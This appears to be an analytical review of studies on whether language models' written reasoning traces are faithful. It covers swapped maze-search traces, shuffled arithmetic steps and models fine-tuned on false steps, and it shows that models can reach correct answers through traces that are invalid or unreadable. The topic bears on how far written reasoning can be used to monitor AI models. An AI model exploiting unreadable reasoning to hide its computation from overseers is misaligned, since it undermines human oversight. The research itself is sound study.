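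Unfamiliar mazes aren't necessarily harder. The original swapped-trace model did better on Drunkard mazes than on the Wilson mazes it had trained on. Drunkard mazes have open chambers with many correct paths between two cells, whereas a single wrong turn in a Wilson maze can make the answer wrong.

The paper's validity figures for the second clean model are probably shares of all outputs, not of correct answers, because they are just below the model's accuracy on every kind of maze. On Wilson mazes, its validity was 42.6% and its accuracy was 43.3%, so on this reading about 98% of its correct answers followed a valid trace. If the 42.6% were a share of correct answers, most of them would have followed an invalid trace. The paper gives a validity of 89.0% on Wilson mazes for the original clean model.

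The order can reverse with less training data. In the earlier version, models trained on only 50,000 SF-style mazes solved 47.0% of new ones after clean training and 23.4% after swapped training. On Wilson mazes, the same two models scored 28.5% and 6.8%. A swapped-trace model might well need more examples, because it has to learn to find paths without a usable search to draw on. However, models trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes scored about the same with clean traces (50.1%) and swapped ones (51.6%), while a second permutation of the swapped traces gave 41.5%.

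### What the models write before the path

The checking program records the first error in each trace because one false step can make many later lines invalid. The table combines all five kinds of test maze.

| First error in the trace | Clean, trained on Wilson | Swapped, trained on Wilson | Clean, trained on SF-style | Swapped, trained on SF-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable line | 35.8% | 10.1% | 31.1% | 4.5% |
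| Closes a cell not on the open list | 10.2% | 59.4% | 18.0% | 61.4% |
| Enters a wall | 3.0% | 30.5% | 3.3% | 34.1% |
| Trace-plan mismatch | 8.2% | 0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Other | 0.2% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| No error | 42.6% | 0% | 39.7% | 0% |

Swapped-trace models fail as one would expect if their traces described searches of a different maze. The trace usually starts at a cell that isn't the start of the maze in the problem, and the program reports an error because that cell isn't on its open list or is a wall. At least nine in ten of these traces are readable from beginning to end, a much higher share than for the clean models. The models have learned to write well-formed search traces, but not for the maze in the problem. The check doesn't establish that each trace is a coherent search of some other maze, because it compares the lines only with the maze in the problem and stops at the first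 error.

A swapped-trace model can't simply read its path off a trace like this, but its answers may still depend on the trace. Valmeekam and colleagues measured whether traces were valid, but didn't test for dependence by editing or replacing a trace at test time while keeping the maze the same. They replaced traces only in the training data, and each trained model then wrote its own. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the experiment as "fully replacing a model's correct 'traces'", which could suggest an intervention on a trained model. Removing the trace altogether would show whether the rise from 10.0% to 83.3% comes from writing a trace at test time or from training on traces.

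In the clean models, validity and accuracy are more closely related than the researchers suggest when they report "a pronounced lack of correlation between solution correctness and trace validity". On average across the five kinds of maze, the clean model trained on SF-style mazes found a correct path for 44.7% of mazes, including 38.7% where the trace was also valid. Traces that break no rule of the search, meaning those with no error or only a mismatch, make up 46.4% of its output. So at least 83% of these traces came before a correct path, compared with at most 11% of the traces that broke a rule.

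The association is strong, but it doesn't prove that the path depends on the trace. A difficult maze could cause errors in the trace and the path separately. An unreadable trace might also make a model unlikely to write a sensible path, regardless of the trace's content.

Mismatches between trace and answer are more direct evidence that the two are separate. In 8.2% of outputs from one clean model and 6.7% from the other, the trace was a sound search that led to one path, but the model then gave a different one. Valmeekam and colleagues treat this as a lack of faithfulness. The model did fail to reproduce the result of its own search, but a copying error in a long path would produce the same mismatch as an answer computed separately.

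The researchers also checked traces from the Searchformer project's models, which have 15 to 175 million parameters and a different network design. Those models, too, produced many correct paths after invalid traces.

### Training on a mixture of valid and swapped traces

Traces from web text or another model would more plausibly be a mix of good and bad than all bad. The researchers therefore swapped a quarter, half or three-quarters of the traces in a set of 50,000 Wilson problems. Accuracy was U-shaped, higher at the two ends than in the middle, as Kambhampati and colleagues also describe.

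The three mixed models solved 64.7%, 61.8% and 60.0% of new Wilson mazes, in order of increasing corruption. These scores are close together, so the U-shape depends mainly on the two models at the ends, which trained on entirely valid or entirely swapped traces. In the earlier version of the paper, such models scored 50.1% and 51.6% with the same number of problems, below all three mixtures. Their scores can change this much between rounds of training, so more runs are needed to confirm the U-shape.

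Two models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often their correct answers follow a valid trace. When a quarter of the training traces were swapped, 84.9% of correct answers followed a valid trace. The share was 81.2% when half were swapped and 30.3% when three-quarters were.

Mixing matching and mismatched traces also creates a problem that doesn't arise when all the traces match or none do: the best way to predict the path depends on whether the trace belongs to the maze. The network can often tell from the first line, which shows where the search begins, but it has to learn to compare that line with the maze. It also has to learn to find paths both with and without a usable search.

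### Reinforcement learning on the answer alone

The researchers then trained the finished models further with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and training raised the probability of the attempts that earned more than the group's average reward. The reward depended on the path, not the trace.

During reinforcement learning, the swapped-trace model's accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 83.3% to 99.5%, while the validity of its traces stayed at zero. The loss argument no longer applies in its original form, because reinforcement learning rewards any trace that happens to precede a correct path, and so could reward text that helps the model in a way the checker can't detect. The answers might depend on the traces more than they did before this stage, and only a test with edited traces could show whether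 they do.

For the clean model trained on Wilson mazes, the share of correct answers on Wilson mazes that followed a valid trace stayed at about 97% to 98%. For the clean model trained on SF-style mazes, trace validity on Wilson mazes fell from 89.0% to 52.1% as accuracy rose.

In most of its new errors, the SF-style model closed a cell that was not on the open list. Across all five kinds of maze, the share of traces with this as their first error rose from 18.0% to 40.2%, with nearly all of the increase coming in the second half of training. Unreadable traces fell from 31.1% to 21.7% over the whole run.

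A trace with this type of error can still be useful. In the 3 × 3 example, a model could leave out "create 1 1 c2 c2" and still close that cell at the right moment. The checker would reject the trace, but the closed cells would still lead round the wall to the goal. A reward for the path alone doesn't penalize the model for dropping lines it doesn't need. Validity might therefore have fallen because the model records its search less carefully but still uses it, or because it has stopped using the search.

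GRPO also changed the models trained on mixtures. Multiplying accuracy by validity gives the share of all Wilson mazes on which each model wrote a valid trace and then a correct path. The remaining correct paths followed invalid traces.

| Training traces swapped | Valid trace and correct path, before GRPO | Invalid trace and correct path, before GRPO | Valid trace and correct path, after GRPO | Invalid trace and correct path, after GRPO |
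|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 54.9% | 9.8% | 75.8% | 6.7% |
| Half | 50.2% | 11.6% | 64.7% | 23.2% |
| Three-quarters | 18.2% | 41.8% | 12.0% | 79.2% |

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that trace validity stays flat or falls while accuracy rises. This fits the models with half or three-quarters of their traces swapped, but in the model with one quarter swapped, validity rose on Wilson, Kruskal and DFS mazes alike, for example from 84.9% to 91.9% on Wilson mazes. In the one-quarter and three-quarters models, GRPO strengthened whichever kind of trace already came before most of the correct paths. This is a natural effect of rewarding whole outputs, since when an attempt succeeds, training makes everything in it more likely, including the trace. On this reading, reinforcement learning on answers amplifies the model's tendencies from earlier training and has no bias of its own against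 valid traces.

### A pretrained model on the same mazes

To test whether the findings extend beyond small models trained from scratch, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-base, a pretrained model with about eight billion parameters. They left its original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of added ones on 50,000 Wilson problems. The traces now used English sentences to state which cell the search was adding or closing and at what cost.

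| Test mazes | Before fine-tuning | Answers only | Valid traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 1.3% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Kruskal | 1.5% | 98.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| DFS | 1.3% | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Drunkard | 14.5% | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| SF-style | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

Valmeekam and colleagues report that fine-tuning on swapped traces raised the model's score on Wilson mazes from 1.3% to 98.0%, with no valid traces. They take this as preliminary evidence that their findings can carry over to pretrained models. But fine-tuning on answers alone gave 99.7%, so the swapped traces contributed nothing to the gain on Wilson mazes. They made no useful difference on Kruskal or DFS mazes, and on Drunkard mazes the swapped-trace model scored 23 points lower than the one trained on answers alone. The swapped-trace model did better only on SF-style mazes,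 by half a point, with both models below 1%.

The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that Qwen3's earlier training may have included maze problems, and that the model may have needed only to learn the answer format. That would explain why answers alone were enough. It would also make the 1.3% a poor measure of the model's prior ability, since a model can fail a direct request just because its path isn't in the required form.

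Valid traces raised the pretrained model's accuracy on DFS mazes from 78.2% to 99.3%, and every correct path there followed a valid trace. Swapped traces have the same form and similar vocabulary but gave only 76.6%, so the gain must have come from the link between the trace and the maze. The small models trained on SF-style mazes did better on DFS mazes with swapped traces than with valid ones. The pretrained model also reversed the small models' order on Drunkard mazes, where valid traces beat swapped ones by 15 points, although answers alone beat both.

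Since Qwen3 solved 99.7% of Wilson mazes without writing any search, the task doesn't require a written search. The small no-trace baseline may have reached only 10.0% because its network had too little capacity, or because paths alone were too hard to learn from with random starting parameters. Extra text from another maze could then have helped the small models overcome a difficulty that the larger, pretrained model never had.

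## School mathematics with swapped and shuffled solutions

In the maze experiments, a small network without traces rarely found a path, so extra text could improve its results a lot. School mathematics allows a finer comparison because researchers can lengthen the required calculation one operation at a time and see where a model without usable steps begins to fail. Puduppully and colleagues made this comparison in September 2026. They generated their problems with iGSM, which Ye, Xu and colleagues built to study how small models learn to solve word problems (*Physics of Language Models*, 2024).

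### A word problem and its four checks

The generator first chooses at random which quantities a problem contains and how they depend on each other, forming a dependency graph with arrows from each quantity to those that depend on it. It then writes one sentence for each stated quantity, shuffles the sentences and adds a question. A program can always use the graph to determine which quantities a solution requires. Ye and colleagues estimate that fifteen-operation problems have at least 7 billion solution patterns, even without counting differences in names and numbers, so a model can't succeed by memorizing patterns.

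Puduppully and colleagues illustrate the task with a problem about animals. Each manatee has 18 ilea (sections of the intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does a salt marsh have?

| Step in the trace | Quantity |
|---|---|
| w = 18 | Ilea per manatee |
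| A = 3 + w = 3 + 18 = 21 | Manatees per salt marsh |
| Q = A = 21 | Salivary glands per manatee |
| m = Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16 | Organs per manatee |
| z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 14 | Organs per salt marsh |

Arithmetic is modulo 23, so 21 + 18 = 39 becomes 16. The walruses are a distraction. The problem doesn't state the number of organs per manatee, and a model has to learn from other problems that ilea and salivary glands are organs. The researchers measure difficulty in operations and count each constant or copied value as one, so this five-operation problem contains only three calculations.

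A trace is valid if it passes four checks:

| Check | An error that fails it |
|---|---|
| Every name has an earlier definition | Writing m = Q + w before defining Q |
| Each step uses exactly the quantities that the graph prescribes | Writing m = A + w, although A and Q are both 21 |
| The arithmetic is right modulo 23 | Writing 21 × 16 = 15 |
| The trace ends with the quantity in the question | Stopping at m |

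A model that always answers 0 is right on about 15% of these problems, so a score near 15% is no evidence that a model can solve any of them. A random guess among 23 numbers is right 4.3% of the time. Since 23 is prime, a product is 0 exactly when one of its factors is 0. If two factors each take all 23 values equally often, their product is 0 about 8.5% of the time, and each further multiplication raises the chance. Some totals are also 0 because the problem lists nothing to count.

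The researchers trained each 12-layer model for 100,000 steps, with 512 new problems of up to fifteen operations per step. They then tested each model on 4,096 problems per difficulty level, including problems with twenty to twenty-three operations, which are longer than any in training.

### Swapped traces and the length of the problem

One model trained on randomly picked traces from other problems. A second model trained on traces from other problems that were matched to the right solution by number of operations. Neither model wrote a valid trace. The table compares the first model with a clean model and a no-trace baseline.

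| Operations | Clean | Swapped | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 7 | 100.0% | 82.3% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 36.6% | 58.2% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 19.9% | 24.7% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 16.5% | 18.0% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 17.4% | 17.7% |
| Mixed, up to 15 | 100.0% | 81.7% | 87.6% |

The 81.7% on mixed problems depends heavily on the mix of problem lengths. To speed up training, Ye and colleagues' generator draws two random numbers and uses the smaller as the number of operations, so short problems are common. Of the 4,096 problems in the mixed test, 1,948 need four operations or fewer, and the swapped-trace model gets almost all of those right. With equal numbers of problems at each length from one to fifteen operations, it would average about 63% and the no-trace baseline about 71%.

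The swapped-trace model does worse than the no-trace baseline at every length from five operations up. Training on irrelevant traces seems to have lowered accuracy here, whereas in mazes it raised accuracy a lot. Matching the number of operations made no difference (81.4%), even though the trace's length was then a clue to the length of the right calculation. Retraining both swapped-trace models from different random starting parameters gave 79.9% and 81.2%. The no-trace figure comes from one run, but all four swapped-trace runs are about six points or more below it.

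One possible reason for the drop in performance is that the trace makes up most of the text the model learns to predict. If the trace belongs to another problem, most of the training goes into predicting names and numbers unrelated to the question. This is consistent with the loss argument, which doesn't establish how quickly a real network approaches the best possible predictor.

Two of the paper's examples show the kind of output expected from the loss argument. In one problem, a bass has 11 of one bone, a shark has the same number of another, and the question is how many bones a shark has. In the other, an enclosure has 13 Gila monsters and 4 more skinks than Gila monsters, and the question is how many animals it has. Before both answers, the swapped-trace model wrote the same three steps about canned peas and canned broth, all with the value 0, and changed only the letters it used as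 names. It then correctly answered 11 and 7. Such similar traces can hardly explain the different answers, so the model must have worked them out from the problems. Puduppully and colleagues call such a trace "pure ritual", but they didn't replace it with a different trace to see whether the answers changed.

Without writing usable steps, this network solves problems with four operations almost perfectly. Its accuracy then declines gradually as problems get longer, and at fifteen operations it is only a few points above the score for always answering 0. Written steps don't become necessary at any single length, and a deeper network or longer training might move the whole decline towards longer problems.

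### Unreadable openings and readable endings

To make the shuffled traces, the researchers scrambled the first 10%, 30%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the sentences. They always scrambled whole sentences, so the 10% setting affected 21% of the tokens on average. The models learned to write an unreadable block followed by ordinary sentences. None of their traces passed the checks.

| Operations | 10% shuffled | 30% shuffled | 50% shuffled | 75% shuffled | 100% shuffled | No trace |
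|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 89.5% | 100.0% |
| 7 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.2% | 86.5% | 53.0% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 95.4% | 90.7% | 51.5% | 12.9% | 58.2% |
| 15 | 98.5% | 74.9% | 42.9% | 0.6% | 4.8% | 24.7% |
| 20 | 83.9% | 43.5% | 18.4% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 18.0% |
| 23 | 60.1% | 27.8% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 17.7% |

With 30% of the sentences shuffled, the model solves 74.9% of fifteen-operation problems, three times as many as the no-trace baseline. In a repeat run it solved 69.4%, so its advantage over the baseline is much larger than the variation between runs. Writing a trace helps this model, although a checker would reject every one.

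The intact sentences explain much of the benefit, because they still break the later part of the calculation into small steps. But those steps need starting values. In one correct solution, the first readable sentence sets a quantity equal to B and gives its value as 13. A later sentence adds 1 to K, with K equal to 22. No readable sentence defines B or K. Both letters and both numbers appear in the scrambled block, and the numbers are the right values for the two quantities the sentences need.

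Training on random order also favors early calculation. In an ordinary trace of the manatee problem, 18 comes before 21, and the model can use the first number to work out the second. In a shuffled block, 21 may come first, so a model can predict it well only if it has already done the addition internally. It then writes the results in a form that people can't follow, and it can use them in later sentences.

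One wrong answer shows what can happen when the transfer fails. The model had to add 14 to the number of Parmesan cheeses in a supermarket, which was 19. The block contained both 19 and 5, the value of a different quantity. In the first readable sentence, the model used the 5, calculating 5 + 14 = 19 instead of 19 + 14 = 10. The later steps carried this mistake forward but were arithmetically correct, and the model answered 19 instead of 10. We would expect this if the answer followed the written steps, though a single spontaneous error is weaker evidence than a deliberate change to the trace.

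Accuracy falls as the block grows, perhaps because the block hides more calculation. In a fifteen-operation problem, 30% of the sentences cover very roughly the first four or five operations, which this network can usually do without readable steps. At 50%, the block covers seven or eight. The no-trace baseline still solves about 94% of seven-operation problems and 85% of eight-operation problems, well above the 42.9% accuracy of the model with half its sentences shuffled. But the baseline has to produce only one number, while a useful block needs several correct values, each linked to the right letter.

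At 75% shuffling, the scores fall far below what a model could get by always answering 0. Puduppully and colleagues report that the models with 75% or 100% shuffling mostly fail to finish their output on problems longer than those in training, so those scores are little evidence of what the models could calculate. The researchers always took the most probable next token. This may work badly for text in random order, because the model could repeat the same likely tokens endlessly.

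Full shuffling also lowers accuracy on short problems, even though the shuffled trace contains every token of the correct solution, including the value of the answer. The model gets 9% of three-operation problems wrong, while the no-trace baseline gets none wrong.

### Errors that leave the answer intact

The clean model trained only on valid traces but sometimes writes invalid ones. The share of its correct answers that follow an invalid trace rises from 0.5% on problems with fifteen operations to 7.5% at twenty and 31.6% at twenty-three. Ye and colleagues could not detect this from their own scores, because they counted a solution as correct only if every step was valid. Puduppully and colleagues sorted these cases by type of error and, where a step used the wrong quantity, by how the model still reached the correct answer.

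| Invalid traces before correct answers | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity with the same value as the right one | 14 | 130 | 234 |
| Wrong value, later multiplied by zero | 4 | 61 | 119 |
| Wrong value that reaches the last step, where the result is still right | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong value that the trace never uses again | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Trace that the checker can't parse | 1 | 54 | 352 |
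| Other | 0 | 5 | 21 |
| Total | 20 | 256 | 750 |

One of the paper's examples contains two such errors. The question is how many items of stationery a school has. The school has 17 sociology labs, each with 15 casual backpacks, and 4 public administration classrooms with no athletic backpacks. The casual backpacks contain no stationery, so the right answer is 0.

The model writes that an athletic backpack holds 17 document boxes. The right value is 0, and the model seems to have copied the 17 from the number of sociology labs in the step before, but it never uses this value again. To find the stationery in a public administration classroom, it should then multiply the number of athletic backpacks by 21, the stationery in each. It multiplies by 0 instead, the stationery in a casual backpack. Since there are no athletic backpacks, the product is 0 either way. The trace fails the checks twice,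 but following its written numbers to the end still gives the right answer.

The same is true of all 377 traces at twenty-three operations in which a step used the wrong quantity (the first four rows of the table). This pattern fits a model that answers from its trace, because harmful errors would lead such a model to wrong answers, leaving only harmless errors among its correct ones. Of the clean model's 2,361 invalid traces at this length, 1,611 came before a wrong answer. The no-trace baseline gets 17.7% of these problems right, so the clean model could hardly have reached 58.0% by ignoring its steps.

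The 352 traces that don't parse are harder to interpret. Some are nearly sound. In one example, the model wrote a capital U where it had defined only a lower-case u, and both the value and the answer were 0. Others might precede answers that didn't come from the trace, including zeros that were correct by luck. The researchers print eight examples of correct answers after invalid traces, and four of those answers are 0, but they chose the examples to illustrate types of error and not as a random sample.

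The task makes harmless errors common. With only 23 possible values, unrelated quantities often have the same value, and a single 0 can cancel the effect of any earlier mistake. In arithmetic with larger numbers, using the wrong quantity would change the answer more often, so one shouldn't expect the 31.6% to hold for other kinds of problem.

Some harmful errors pass the checks. In one case, the model had to multiply the number of each kind of animal by its bone count and add up the products. It used the right six numbers but swapped the bone counts of the crocodiles and the lizards. Its last step gave 22 instead of 20, and it answered 22. The checker accepts this trace because it doesn't check how a step combines its inputs. On problems with fifteen operations, all 20 valid traces followed by wrong answers contain this kind of error. On problems with twenty operations, 124 of 132 do.

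Accuracy on the longest problems varies considerably between clean models. At twenty-three operations, the first run scored 58.0%, the second 47.3%, and a third with twice as much training 58.5%. The share of correct answers with an invalid trace was more stable, at about 32%, 32% and 29%. All three models are weaker than the original. Ye and colleagues reported a valid trace and a correct answer on 76.8% of these problems, compared with 39.7% for the first new model. The researchers don't explain the shortfall, and a model as good as the original might write fewer invalid traces.

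### Correct steps that the question doesn't need

Ye and colleagues found that their models almost never calculated an unnecessary quantity, such as the number of walruses in the manatee problem. They concluded that the models plan which quantities they need before writing. They supported this with probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal state. By the end of the question, the probes could usually predict which quantities the solution would need.

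The training traces also contained only necessary steps, so Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces that calculate every quantity in the problem. At fifteen operations, only 40% of its traces were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the clean model. At twenty-three operations, it answered 68.7% of problems correctly in one run and 67.0% in a second, both higher than any clean run. The extra steps may have helped by giving the model practice with longer traces. Unlike the steps in swapped traces, they were correct for the given problem.

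The researchers also changed the question while keeping the rest of the problem the same. In training, the question always asks for the quantity at the end of the dependency graph, so a model that always works towards that quantity can appear to select the steps the question needs. When the researchers asked about a different quantity in twenty-operation problems, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps in the trace rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. Most of these steps led towards the original endpoint. More than 96% of correct answers still had traces without unnecessary steps, so the models usually do adapt to the question.

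### Longer calculations and unfamiliar mazes

Swapped traces did not help on longer arithmetic problems, though they did on unfamiliar mazes. Even among models trained on Wilson mazes, the swapped-trace model solved 11.7% of Drunkard mazes and the clean model solved none. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results differ because an unfamiliar maze has a new layout on a grid of the same size, while a longer word problem needs more serial computation, meaning calculations that depend on the results of earlier ones.

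Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give this idea a mathematical form. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that a network can carry out without passing through a step that people can interpret. In a standard transformer, information moves only upwards through the layers or forwards to later tokens. To send a result from the top layer back to the bottom, the network has to write a token and read it in again. If every token counts as interpretable, the depth for L layers of width D and a text of T tokens grows at most in proportion to

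L × (log T + log D)

For the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, one of Google's open-weight language models, they calculate an upper limit of 4,370 + 8 log₂ T elementary operations, where T is the length of the text. Doubling the length therefore adds only 8 operations to the limit. A trace about canned peas gives a network more positions to work in at once, but it barely lengthens the chain of calculations unless the written tokens carry results forward. These limits count very small operations inside a network, so they can't be used to predict how many iGSM operations a model can manage.

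The tokens can carry results forward even if people can't read them, as the shuffled block seems to do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition would then not count the tokens as interpretable steps, so the opaque depth would be much greater.

Ye and colleagues' experiments also suggest that depth matters. A narrow 20-layer network did much better on iGSM than a wide 4-layer one with about twice as many parameters. Both networks wrote out their steps, so writing out steps doesn't remove the need for depth. The researchers attribute this to the network still having to work out internally which quantity to calculate next.

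Large models may benefit more from irrelevant text than these small ones do. Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on competition mathematics without letting it write any reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when a meaningless string of numbers came before the answer. Such a model might also benefit from a swapped trace, particularly on problems it can split into parts and work on in parallel.

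The serial explanation is plausible for arithmetic but less complete for mazes, since finding a way through a 30 × 30 grid can also take many dependent steps. One difference is that the answer in iGSM is a single number, so a model without a usable trace has to finish the calculation before it writes anything. A path through a maze is a long sequence of moves, and a model can use each move it has written to work out the next.

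Valmeekam and colleagues ran a maze test that more closely resembles adding operations to a problem. They trained a model on valid search traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, then gave it mazes that need longer searches. They report that its accuracy fell from 67.8% on new mazes in the training range to 16.2% on mazes with traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. The share of correct answers that followed an invalid trace rose from 12.1% to 48.2%, much as it did for the clean model in iGSM. Giving these longer mazes to a swapped-trace model would test the serial explanation more directly. If the explanation is right, that model should lose accuracy faster than the clean one as the searches get longer.

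## Pretrained language models fine-tuned on false steps

Unlike a network trained from scratch on corrupted traces, a pretrained model has already seen a great deal of sound reasoning in ordinary language, so it might learn the corruption or go back to writing correct steps. Qwen3-8B learned the corruption in mazes, but the traces there were search records, which are an unusual kind of text for a language model. Question answering and competition mathematics are closer to what people use these models for.

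### A question type and a supporting fact

Bhambri and colleagues built two-part traces for three data sets. Like the trace in the earlier museum example, each one contains a question type (the classification step) and a quotation of the relevant facts (the retrieval step). A program can mark each part right or wrong.

| Data set | Content | Training / test questions | Types | Facts usually needed |
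|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Which events in a person's life happened at the same time | 3,798 / 950 | 4 | One or two |
| MARCO | Real queries to the search engine Bing, with web passages | 5,000 / 1,000 | 5 | One paragraph |
| bAbI | Artificial reading exercises | 3,773 / 376 | 11 | About three |

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers trained each model on answers alone, on correct traces followed by answers, and on incorrect traces followed by the same correct answers.

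The question about the museum job is from the CoTemp QA test set. The passage lists ten facts about the man, Morus Hasratyan, who was at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. After training on incorrect traces, the Llama model produced this output:

| Part of the output | What the model wrote | Correct version |
|---|---|---|
| Type | overlap | during |
| Fact, written twice | He worked for Royal Air Force College Cranwell in February 1959 | He worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975 |
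| Answer | History Museum of Armenia | History Museum of Armenia |

The quoted fact doesn't include the museum's name or the right years, so the model must have taken the name from the passage, which was still in its context when it wrote the answer.

### Answer accuracy on the three data sets

Correct answers like this one were common, but the effect of incorrect traces on accuracy varied, as the results from Bhambri and colleagues show.

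| Data set and model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

On CoTemp QA, fine-tuning on incorrect traces gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning on correct ones, by 11 points for Qwen and 6 for Llama. The gain over fine-tuning on answers alone was only 3.6 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama, which could easily be chance with 950 test questions. The evidence is clearer that correct traces lowered accuracy. On MARCO, both models did better with correct traces than with incorrect ones. On bAbI, Llama scored 8 points lower with incorrect traces than with correct ones, while Qwen got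 three more questions right.

Even that gain is doubtful. The paper reports identical bAbI scores for Llama and Qwen after training on correct traces, both for answers and for each of the two steps. An error breakdown in an earlier version implies that Qwen answered about 96.5% correctly, so Qwen's row in the table may be a copy of Llama's.

Answer format may also affect some of these scores. Before fine-tuning, Qwen scored 6.4% on CoTemp QA and 0% on bAbI, and training on answers alone raised them to 60.3% and 97.9%. The reference answers in CoTemp QA are lists with brackets and quotation marks, which a model is unlikely to produce without this training. Qwen's 3.4% on MARCO after training on answers alone is also suspiciously low, since the smaller Llama model scored 33.4%. Qwen's large gain on MARCO from adding traces may have little to do with reasoning.

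Correct traces might not help with CoTemp QA because a model must compare the dates and choose the museum before it can quote the sentence about the museum. The trace contains only the result of that comparison. In a written calculation, by contrast, each step is easier than the whole problem.

Bhambri and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on CoTemp QA with traces that do show the work. They took these from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and kept only those that ended in the right answer. For a question about a woman who worked for TDC from 2004 to 2006, R1 goes through nine other employers and compares the dates of each. The researchers also tested summaries and explanations of R1's traces. They report that the full R1 traces gave the best performance and the short correct traces the worst.

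The researchers then asked 100 people to rate the traces for interpretability, 25 for each kind. They rated the long traces lowest, at 3.39 out of 5, and the short correct ones highest, at 4.86. The researchers conclude that the best traces for training a model may not be the best to show users. That seems right, but the long traces also differ from the short ones in length and in how much of the work they contain, so their success in training is not evidence that false steps are harmless.

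### Do the models write false facts?

The step scores should show whether the models learned to write incorrect traces. On MARCO and bAbI they were as follows:

| Data set and model | Type, correct traces | Type, incorrect traces | Facts, correct traces | Facts, incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.4% | 6.9% | 40.6% | 52.5% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 59.9% | 20.0% | 21.4% | 43.9% |
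| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 61.7% | 17.8% | 24.7% | 0% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 61.7% | 3.5% | 24.7% | 0% |

MARCO's test set has 200 questions of each type, so a model that picked types without using the question would score about 20% on question type. After training on incorrect traces, Llama scores exactly 20% and Qwen scores 6.9%. To score that far below chance, Qwen must have learned something about which type is right, so its false labels still carry some information about the true ones.

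The scores for facts are puzzling because a model trained only on false facts should rarely quote the right ones. The two models trained this way score 0% on bAbI, as expected, but 57% and 74% on CoTemp QA. On MARCO they score higher than the models trained on correct facts.

Bhambri and colleagues don't state what counts as a match in the retrieval step. If the program requires an exact match with the right facts, the models trained on false facts mostly went back to quoting the right ones on CoTemp QA, though their training data gave them no reason to. The MARCO result would be even stranger, because training models to quote the wrong paragraph would have made them better at finding the right one. The paper's printed outputs don't fit an exact-match requirement well either. In the Hasratyan example, both models quote a wrong fact, and the appendix contains five more incorrect traces with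 wrong facts. But the researchers chose these examples to illustrate incorrect traces, so they may not be typical.

A looser rule, such as counting shared words, could give false facts high scores on CoTemp QA because all the sentences are about the same person. For the Hasratyan question, Qwen quoted a sentence about a university in Lisbon that contains 5 of the 12 words in the sentence about the museum (his two names, "for", "from" and "to"). But the simple sentences in bAbI also tend to share words, so this rule would be very unlikely to give exactly 0% there.

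The program might instead compare each quoted fact with the false fact chosen for that question. High scores would then mean that the models had learned the corruption well. But the Hasratyan passage has nine wrong facts, and a model could rarely guess which one the researchers had picked unless the choices followed a pattern. The two models also quoted different wrong facts for this question, so at most one could have matched.

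Which rule the paper used matters for its main claim. Under an exact-match rule, most of the CoTemp QA traces would have a wrong label followed by the right fact, so a right answer would be unsurprising. Qwen's 63.9% would then mostly reflect its use of the correct fact in its trace. Under either of the other rules, the model might be quoting false facts nearly every time. Counting how often the quoted sentence contains the answer would settle this.

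The evidence from bAbI is better. Both models' traces scored 0% for facts, so these pretrained models seem to have kept the corruption they were trained on, and they still answered 95.2% and 86.2% of questions correctly. The traces may contain some correct content, though, because a strict scoring rule might give no credit to a trace that quotes two of three necessary facts.

### Correct answers after traces with errors

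The most prominent number in the paper concerns a model trained on correct traces. Bhambri and colleagues report that correct traces led to correct solutions on only 28% of test problems. This sounds as if a correct trace usually comes before a wrong answer, but 28% matches the share of all CoTemp QA problems on which Qwen got both the trace and the answer right. Combining its accuracy with the error breakdown in the earlier version gives the full picture:

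| Trace | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps correct | 27.9% | 20.9% |
| At least one step wrong | 25.0% | 26.2% |

Qwen therefore answered correctly after 57% of its correct traces and 49% of the others. The link between trace and answer accuracy is weak, though stronger than the 28% suggests. Based on a chi-squared test, the researchers describe the two as statistically independent.

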